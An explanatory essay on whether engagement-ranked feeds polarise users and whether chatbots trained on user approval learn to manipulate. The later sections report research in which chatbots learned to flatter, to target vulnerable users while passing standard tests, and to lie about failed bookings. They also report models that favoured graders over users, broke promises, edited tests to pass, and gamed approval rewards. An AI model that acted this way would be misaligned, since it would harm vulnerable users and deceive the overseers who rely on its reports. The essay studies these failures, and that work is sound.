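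Moving the hostile posts did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. This is some evidence against the claim that firms cannot afford to show less of this material. But a change of a fraction of a percent can matter to a platform, and an experiment on 1,256 people would easily miss it. In another field experiment, a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and YouTube, and engagement fell.

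In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

Among that quarter, people who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative, by 0.12 SD on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no measurable effect on political views. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party allegiance.

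Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and in a small subsample their chronological feeds then also contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. If people keep following these accounts, turning off the ranking will not undo its effects. The null result from Facebook would then be weaker evidence that ranking doesn't affect opinion, because participants had already been using the ranked feed when Guess and colleagues turned it off.

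A lasting effect would also mean that changing the software might not correct the harm. But nobody in the experiment had the ranking switched on and then off again, so the lasting effect is an inference. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that make them easier to influence. The team adjusted for differences such as age and education but could not adjust for personality.

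It is also unclear how much of the rightward shift came from optimising for engagement. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and people who switched to it used X more. The preferences of the platform's owner, Elon Musk, may also have shaped the political effects. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform.

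The ranked feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. This change in sources is more worrying than the shift to the right, which does not in itself mean that public judgment has been damaged.

### What experiments on individuals miss

These experiments compare people whose feeds researchers changed with other people in the same society. If ranking affects both groups equally, for instance by making politicians more aggressive, the comparison will not detect it. A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose a person's polarisation is:

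y = a + b × x + c × X

Here x is 1 if the person's own feed is ranked and 0 otherwise, and X is the share of the population with ranked feeds. The effect of the person's own feed is b, the effect of everyone else's feeds is c, and the person's polarisation from other causes is a.

An experiment that switches a few thousand people to chronological feeds leaves nearly everyone else on ranked ones. Comparing the two groups shows how people's own feeds affect their polarisation, but it misses the effect of other people's ranked feeds, because both groups are exposed to that. Turning off ranking for everyone would remove both effects. If people's own feeds raise their polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and other people's feeds raise it by 0.3, the experiment finds less than a tenth of the total.

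There are several ways c could be large. The users to whom Guess and colleagues gave chronological feeds still saw posts by friends with ranked feeds, and still discussed politics with people who used them. Politicians and news outlets also adapt to what spreads, as European parties did after Facebook changed its formula in 2018, and people without any account then hear the harsher language on television. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a similar loop among ordinary users, who seek attention and so repeat whatever behaviour the ranking rewards. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their own chronological baseline, which is full of posts by people who have learned what the ranked feed promotes.

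Short experiments also reveal little about what happens over years. Suppose a ranked feed adds 0.01 SD to a user's polarisation every month. If none of this fades, the total after three months is 0.03 SD, about the smallest effect the Facebook experiment could detect. After ten years it is 1.2 SD, more than the whole rise in American polarisation since 1978. If half of the accumulated effect fades each month, the total never exceeds 0.02 SD. A three-month experiment could easily detect no effect in either case.

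A feed could also have large effects on a few people even if its average effect is small. If it raised the polarisation of one user in a thousand by 3 SD and didn't affect anyone else, the average effect would be 0.003 SD, far too small for any of these experiments to detect. Facebook had about 208 million active adult users in the United States in 2020, so one in a thousand would be about 208,000 people.

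Even a small average effect can matter if the outcome is close. Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook lowered Trump's share of the two-party vote in their sample by 1.16 percentage points, and many elections are decided by smaller margins. However, the estimate narrowly missed their threshold for significance, and they warn against applying it to the whole electorate.

### Whether the missing effects are large

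None of this is evidence that the social effect is large. In the model, an experiment would give the same result of 0.03 SD whether c was 0.3, zero or −0.3, so the result is not evidence for any of these values over the others. c could be negative if, for instance, hostile feeds led newspapers and schools to put more effort into correcting rumours. A small b may count slightly against a large c, because a feed that barely changes its own readers gives them little to pass on. But politicians could still change their behaviour because they believe the feed matters.

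Cunningham suggests that the overall effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what the Facebook experiments would measure, because they treated few people, for a short time, and changed little of their political information. A measured effect of 0.03 SD, just at the edge of detection, would then imply an overall effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD. American polarisation rises by 0.021 SD a year, or about 0.3 SD in 15 years, so the experiments are compatible with social media having caused all of the increase since it became popular.

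Cunningham nonetheless doubts that it did, for reasons that do not depend on the experiments. American polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Social media accounts for perhaps a quarter of people's exposure to political news, and cable television and talk radio also carry a great deal of partisan material. Across a dozen countries, polarisation shows no consistent trend and no clear connection with internet access.

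These comparisons are better evidence about c than any of the experiments because they include effects on people outside the platforms. But the figures on internet use stop in 2012, and a harsher political culture that began online could also have reached people who were offline. The comparison between countries could miss an effect that occurs only where politics is already hostile. Polarisation is also only one kind of damage, and long-run evidence on what people know or whom they believe might look different.

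Engagement ranking probably makes political life somewhat more hostile, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of American polarisation. This alone does not support the case for catastrophe, which requires damage to shared knowledge that accumulates faster than societies repair it. None of these experiments found such accumulation, but none ran long enough to rule it out.

A better experiment would change the feeds of everyone in some towns or regions for a year or more and leave feeds elsewhere unchanged. It would measure the effects neighbours have on each other, and a long enough follow-up would show whether those effects fade when the old feed returns. It would still miss changes in national politicians and media, which reach every region, and it would need a platform's cooperation.

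## Training a chatbot on user approval: experiments on manipulation

The experiments on feeds left open whether software could learn to change its users to get more clicks. Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that it could. A system built to maximise clicks can show people what they already like, but it may do better by changing what they like so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell says people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the system would push users towards extremes. Ashton and Franklin (2022) quote his claim that the algorithm, like "any rational entity", learns to modify its environment, which in this case is the user's mind.

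If this is right, systems trained on engagement can behave like agents with a goal, even if nobody gave them one. Researchers have tested the idea in simulated feeds and then in chatbots. With chatbots, they could also check whether the behaviour stays in one domain and whether developers would notice it.

### When changing the user pays

Russell's argument only works if the system's score depends on the later effects of its choices. As a made-up example, suppose a feed shows someone two posts in a row, each about either football or partisan politics. At first the person clicks on 40% of football posts and 30% of partisan ones. Seeing one partisan post makes them like partisan posts more, and they click on the next one 60% of the time.

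| First post | Second post | Chance of first click | Chance of second click | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Football | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Football | Partisan | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Partisan | Football | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Partisan | Partisan | 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.9** |

A learner scored only on the next click shows football both times, and the person's tastes stay as they were. A learner scored on total clicks shows partisan posts both times, because it loses 0.1 clicks at the first step and gains 0.2 at the second. If the second click counts for only a fraction γ of the first, changing the person's tastes pays when:

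0.3 + 0.6γ > 0.4 + 0.4γ

This holds whenever γ is above one half. The learner can try the four sequences many times and keep the one with the most clicks, so it doesn't need any concept of a taste or a person.

A short-sighted learner, scored on the next click, has no incentive to change people, but it can still do so by accident. If the person had clicked on 45% of partisan posts from the start, it would have shown those posts too, with the same effect on the person's tastes.

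Keeping a learner short-sighted is also harder than it sounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner would not learn to act on it, and "revealed" if the learner would. They built a simple game in which one action loses half a point now but adds a full point to the next step's reward. Ordinary learners scored only on the current step almost never took that action. The team then trained many learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, this selection often revealed the incentive, and learners began to take the action even though each was still training only on its immediate reward. One common type of learner failed to stay short-sighted even without this selection, in three of five runs.

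A company does something similar if it trains a feed on the next click but keeps whichever version has more active users a week later. This selection is much weaker, because the company compares a few versions instead of repeatedly copying winners, and a one-week test cannot reward changes that take months. Still, engineers cannot rule out the incentive just by checking what the feed is trained on.

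Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a political feed. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it learns to make different recommendations than it would have if its recommendations couldn't change the user. Their recommender made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for the total number of clicks. They assumed that posts from the opposing side strengthen people's existing views, which some research on social media supports.

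With left-wing users, the learner spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they clicked on. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more left-wing. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left-wing posts first and right-wing posts second. It didn't use the strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their behaviour in the simulation.

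This confirms the logic of Russell's argument, but Kasirzadeh and Evans had written the polarising effect into the simulation. Real people seem much harder to move, since a week of extra hostile posts on X made users only about two degrees colder towards the other party. Even in the simulation, manipulation got only about as many clicks as a crude rule that showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source. Yet the learner learned the manipulative strategy every time the researchers retrained it, so a strategy does not have to get many more clicks than the alternatives for training to find it.

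Companies use reinforcement learning in real feeds. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender whose watch time rose by 0.61% in an A/B test after training on users' feedback. But reinforcement learning meets Russell's condition only if the reward includes what users do after the current recommendation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, argue that training over long horizons gives a system a direct incentive to shift people's preferences, and that designers should estimate those shifts before releasing it. Russell's argument is a sound warning about how companies might train feeds, but these studies do not show that any existing feed has learned to shift users' preferences.

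### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

A chatbot can influence someone in more ways than a feed can, because it writes its own replies and can fit them to what the person has just told it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot would learn if its only reward were the user's approval.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models simulated the users, each with an opening message and in some cases a personal history, and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the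 first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with the new version.

There were about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, and the chatbot learned a different harmful behaviour in each:

- In therapy-style conversations, users described a temptation such as drugs, gambling or violence, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
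- In booking conversations, users wanted a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed and users could not see the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of the trip.
- Some users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, for the first time. In the simulation they enjoyed it if they went ahead, and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and more of them went ahead.
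- Users with strong political opinions got more and more agreement, however extreme their views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

Most of this did not require the foresight that Russell's argument assumes. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so the chatbot could not benefit from changing the user and only had to find a weakness the user already had. Williams and colleagues therefore call this "feedback gaming" rather than tampering. The advice on risky activities is closer to the two-step example, because the chatbot's first message affected what the user did and therefore how they rated the next message. The team also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and the harm did not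 increase much. They suspect that their method was too weak for longer conversations. The experiments therefore provide no evidence of a chatbot cultivating a user over weeks, but a chatbot could still do serious damage without planning beyond its next message.

### Harm to a few users that tests miss

Not everyone in a therapy conversation wants to hear that they should relapse, so Williams and colleagues reran that experiment with most users rating harmful replies badly and only a minority rating them well. The minority's profiles suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful impulses while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the profiles no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible, so it could recognise them from other cues.

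A small calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. The average ratings are then:

- encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14
- honest advice for everyone: 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94
- encouragement for the vulnerable only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

The chatbot that targets vulnerable users gets the highest average score. Most users have good judgment, but they can't prevent this because they never see the harmful replies. A company that looked only at the average would see a gain of 0.08 points, or 1%. But training works on individual conversations, and encouraging a vulnerable user raises the score for that conversation by four points.

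Williams and colleagues found that their chatbots often scored no worse on published tests for sycophancy and toxic language after training than before, and the scores of the chatbot that targeted 2% of users did not change. Such tests can miss the manipulation because they use general questions that rarely include the cues the chatbot has learned to respond to. A model asked to judge conversations from the training data could spot the blatant cases, but only the developer has those conversations. These results seriously weaken the claim that the damage is visible, at least where the harm falls on few people and each of them talks to the chatbot in private.

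The team then tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A developer relying on those scores would have thought the remedy was working.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the training conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The team tried several versions, including a finer scale of harm and a written set of principles. This helped more, but no version worked reliably across all the settings. In the booking conversations, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, which customers would have found out about anyway, but the chatbot learned to raise doubts about the trip instead. For instance, it asked whether the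 user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini did not flag this as harmful, and a customer might not notice the manipulation either.

Williams and colleagues also asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it had not been trained on such reasoning. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about the chatbot's goals. But it suggests that a developer looking for openly malicious reasoning would usually find none.

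### What happens with real users

The main weakness of this work is that no real person took part. The researchers decided how simulated users would respond, including that risky choices would turn out to be enjoyable, and they acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. They argue that the result requires only a small minority of real users to respond this way. That is plausible, since a 2026 study of real conversations with Claude found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgment. But real feedback is much scarcer and noisier than the simulated users' ratings of every reply, and the experiment does not show whether a chatbot could learn the same targeting from it.

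Work that Wen and colleagues released at about the same time did involve real people. According to Williams and colleagues, it showed that training a model on evaluators' ratings can make it better at persuading them that its wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. The evaluators were judging answers rather than seeking help, and the model had no information about them as individuals.

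Meta has run a closer test on its own customers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, hearts that users attach to about one message in a thousand. They trained a model on a million past examples to predict which replies would receive hearts, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

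| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,280 in the aggressive version. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version replied with farewells turn after turn.

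This is evidence that training on approval produces behaviour that users did not ask for, but the behaviour is much milder than what Williams and colleagues found. The trick was also easy to see, and it probably reduced engagement, because a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye gives people less reason to stay. Rewarding approval and rewarding time spent can therefore favour different behaviour, and a company that rewards both may find that each limits the other.

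However, Han and colleagues could have missed harm to a small group. They read sample replies and measured how positive the language was. These checks would detect a change in tone across all conversations more easily than bad advice to a few people. Their training data contained about 100,000 hearts. If 2% of users were vulnerable and reacted as often as everyone else, about 2,000 of those hearts came from them. Nobody has tested whether that is enough for a chatbot to learn to treat them differently. The model that predicted hearts received up to ten earlier turns of each conversation, so it had some information to tell users apart.

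### Whether the behaviour stays in its domain

Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned on one topic consistently carried over to other topics of the same kind, and often to a different kind of conversation. A chatbot that learns to flatter people in therapy conversations may therefore behave harmfully in other conversations too. Earlier in 2024, Denison and colleagues had reported that models trained on a specially designed series of tasks, beginning with sycophancy, went on in very rare cases to tamper with their own rewards.

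Later evidence comes from a different kind of training, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether models learn to satisfy the grader instead of the people the answers are for. Models' behaviour usually doesn't show which they are doing, because the grader normally rewards what users and developers want. The researchers therefore taught models that the grader rewarded something different from what users and developers wanted.

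They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy said, for example, that the grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another. The documents for the other copy said the reverse. None of them described how an AI model behaves. The team then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated:

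gap = rate of a style when the grader favours it − rate of that style when the opposing party favours it

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Comparing two opposite beliefs matters because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

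A similar experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found that it could finish its task only by using it. When a late version of o3 believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. With those beliefs reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

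The team also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

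None of this shows that training on user approval makes a model dangerous in other work. The o3 models were trained with a grader that checked their work, and they favored the grader over users, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may try to please the user in ordinary chat and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. Their evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the versions of o3 they tested lacked the safety training given to models released to customers.

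Both kinds of training may teach the model to look for whatever earns a high score. If so, its behaviour depends less on the subject of the conversation than on what it infers someone is measuring. This would weaken the argument that engagement-trained systems are safe because they are narrow, particularly if developers train one model on both chat and agentic work. Nobody has yet trained a model on user approval alone and then applied Højmark and colleagues' method to it.

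A model that tries to work out how it is being scored may also behave better when it is tested. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's style. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader. These findings are some evidence against the claim that such systems are not agentic, but the models had many kinds of training besides any on user feedback.

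### How much weight approval gets

Developers can fairly reply that Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on approval alone, whereas in commercial chatbots approval is weighed against other rewards. Meta's experiment with hearts partly supports this. When approval had a weight of 0.1, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, it made up about 9% of the total and the team saw no obvious gaming. When approval had a weight of 0.3, it made up about 23% and the team saw obvious gaming.

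Few developers have published such weights. OpenAI gave none in its account of its training, and its April 2025 update to GPT-4o became sycophantic after the company added a reward based on users' ratings. A modest weight on user approval is also less reassuring if the other rewards apply to different conversations. Han and colleagues trained for safety on one set of prompts and for hearts on another. They suggest rewarding hearts in future versions only when the reply is also helpful, so that both rewards apply to the same message.

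Meta gives users' reactions a smaller direct role in training chatbots that people use for company. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, because users' own signals were too noisy. Meta used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep talking only to help choose the sample replies the model learned from.

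But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta judged each new version by its effect on engagement in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged. This resembles the setup Krueger and colleagues warned about, in which training rewards one reply at a time while an outer process selects for what users do over a week. Selection over eight rounds is far weaker than in their simulation, but the company is selecting for engagement more than approval's share of the reward suggests.

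Nie and colleagues trained one version too hard on their model of what users like, and active users engaged 2.9% less. They then limited how far later versions could push their score on that model. The A/B test caught the mistake because engagement fell. Meta would have had to rely on its safety classifiers and red-teaming to stop a version that kept a few vulnerable users talking by flattering them.

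## The sycophantic GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

Meta caught a bad version in an A/B test because engagement fell. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and found that users liked it. The update flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days of release. The company later explained what had happened and journalists interviewed its staff, so the case offers unusually detailed evidence on whether a developer can detect and reverse this kind of failure.

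### How the update passed its tests

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose an honest reply scores 7 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are:

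- honest reply: 7(1 − w) + 5w = 7 − 2w
- flattering reply: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering reply scores higher once w, the weight on approval, is above 0.2. Two changes that each add 0.15 to w would do no visible harm alone, but together they would make flattery the better strategy.

OpenAI had relied on users' preferences well before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025) that a shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The blogger ziyunli quotes further passages of their story, which describe a method that staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but GPT-4o was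 popular with users. Engineers kept using the method despite some colleagues' warnings that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose the April update. Engineers made many candidates and ran A/B tests on the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Cheng and colleagues had found that people intended to return to a flattering chatbot, and OpenAI's tests measured whether users actually returned.

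The tests OpenAI ran before involving users also produced good results, but none of the tests that governed releases measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly checked whether a malicious user could get dangerous help. They were therefore unlikely to catch the model flattering an ordinary user who asked for advice.

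Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH by hand and said it felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers found the behaviour slightly off but worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts leave it unclear whether the people who approved the release knew what was wrong or only that some colleagues disliked the model.

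OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it had responded well. The programmer Willison (2025) said the company's biggest miss was giving automated tests and A/B tests more weight than its testers' judgment. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, gives a more sympathetic account, in which odd models are common during development and relying on an impression feels risky when hundreds of other signals look fine. A company that held back every model its testers found slightly strange might release very little.

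### From release to rollback

OpenAI expected users to find the update fairly subtle. The withdrawal went as follows:

| Date in 2025 | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release. |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete. Chief executive Sam Altman announces improved "intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users complain of absurd flattery. OpenAI monitors their feedback and decides by Sunday to withdraw the update. Late that night it changes the standing instructions ChatGPT receives, to reduce the problem quickly. |
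| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer one. |

The withdrawal was fast for a product with 500 million weekly users. Engineers still had the old version, and the new one did not resist removal. But OpenAI acted after the public had spotted a problem that its own measurements had missed. For example, when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

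People in the A/B test liked a model that others ridiculed within a day. One likely reason is that each person in the test saw only their own conversations. A single compliment can be pleasant and even believable, but it loses its value when people compare notes and find that the chatbot has called them all geniuses. If so, the public noticed HH's sycophancy because the flattery was crude and people shared examples of it. If a chatbot gave bad advice privately to a few vulnerable people, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the public would be much less likely to notice.

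*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if people tire of flattery, but HH had also won on users' daily returns, which already reflect more than a user's reaction to one reply. In its second explanation, OpenAI made the more useful promise to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests looked good.

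### The version that OpenAI restored

The restored version, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged on X that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Developers often improve several abilities in one update, so undoing a harmful change can also undo unrelated progress.

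In March, before HH existed, Altman and other company leaders had received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress in conversations. GPT-4o remained the default model until 7 August, 100 days after the rollback.

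Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. These cases do not show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot, because some people may have turned to it when they were already becoming ill. HH was in full use for only about four days, so it cannot explain problems that began in March and continued through the summer.

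OpenAI therefore removed an obvious failure in days but left a milder one in place for months, which probably did more harm because it lasted much longer. Users did not complain about it in the same way, and some of those it affected most thought the conversations were the best they had ever had.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI published its first estimates of this kind in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The absolute numbers below, which The Decoder also gives, assume 800 million weekly users. The last two columns show the reported reduction in replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations.

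| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Reduction in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Reduction in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | about 80% | 42% |

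One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would overstate the total. The figures also do not show whether chatbot use caused the signs, because any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who do not use chatbots.

The estimates are uncertain because rare conditions are hard to count. In a hypothetical group of one million people, suppose 700 show signs of psychosis or mania. Software that recognises 90% of them would find 630. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would add 999 false alarms, for a total of 1,629, more than twice the true number. Stricter software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially.

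The later models seem to be safer, but "safer" mostly means closer to OpenAI's guidelines. Clinicians judging the same reply agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. On a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated grader passed 92% of the October model's replies and 27% of those from the August version of GPT-5, even though the August model had replaced GPT-4o partly to reduce such problems. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, outside reviewers from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but said it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

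Some mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI may be understating the risk. Studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, and constant agreement could affect many who never show the signs that OpenAI counts. OpenAI's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes. But it is a reason not to treat more frequent use as proof that a product is helping.

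### Removing a model that people were attached to

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reported that many people on Reddit were angry, including one who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and on 12 August it returned for all paying users. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that some customers had been cancelling their subscriptions.

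VentureBeat reported that Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice, saying only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers kept it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still build it into their own software through the API.

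*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the 0.1% at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The true number may have been several times higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT each day. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because only paying customers had the option. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

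These users protested again. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived while Altman was a guest on a podcast, and some people used the API to build their own copies. One wrote on X that other models only said "I love you", while GPT-4o had made them feel it. The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that feeling accepted by a chatbot can be rewarding in much the same way as being accepted by a person. Some users might benefit, by practising social skills for instance, but those who came to depend on GPT-4o could grieve for it as they would for a friend.

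When a company corrects a model that users are attached to, it loses customers, and the people it is trying to protect suffer a loss, which may be worst for those with little other support. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that suddenly taking away a chatbot someone relies on for life advice could hurt them, even if the chatbot should have been more careful with that advice. Withdrawing the model gradually and helping dependent users would be kinder, but it would leave them using the faulty model for longer.

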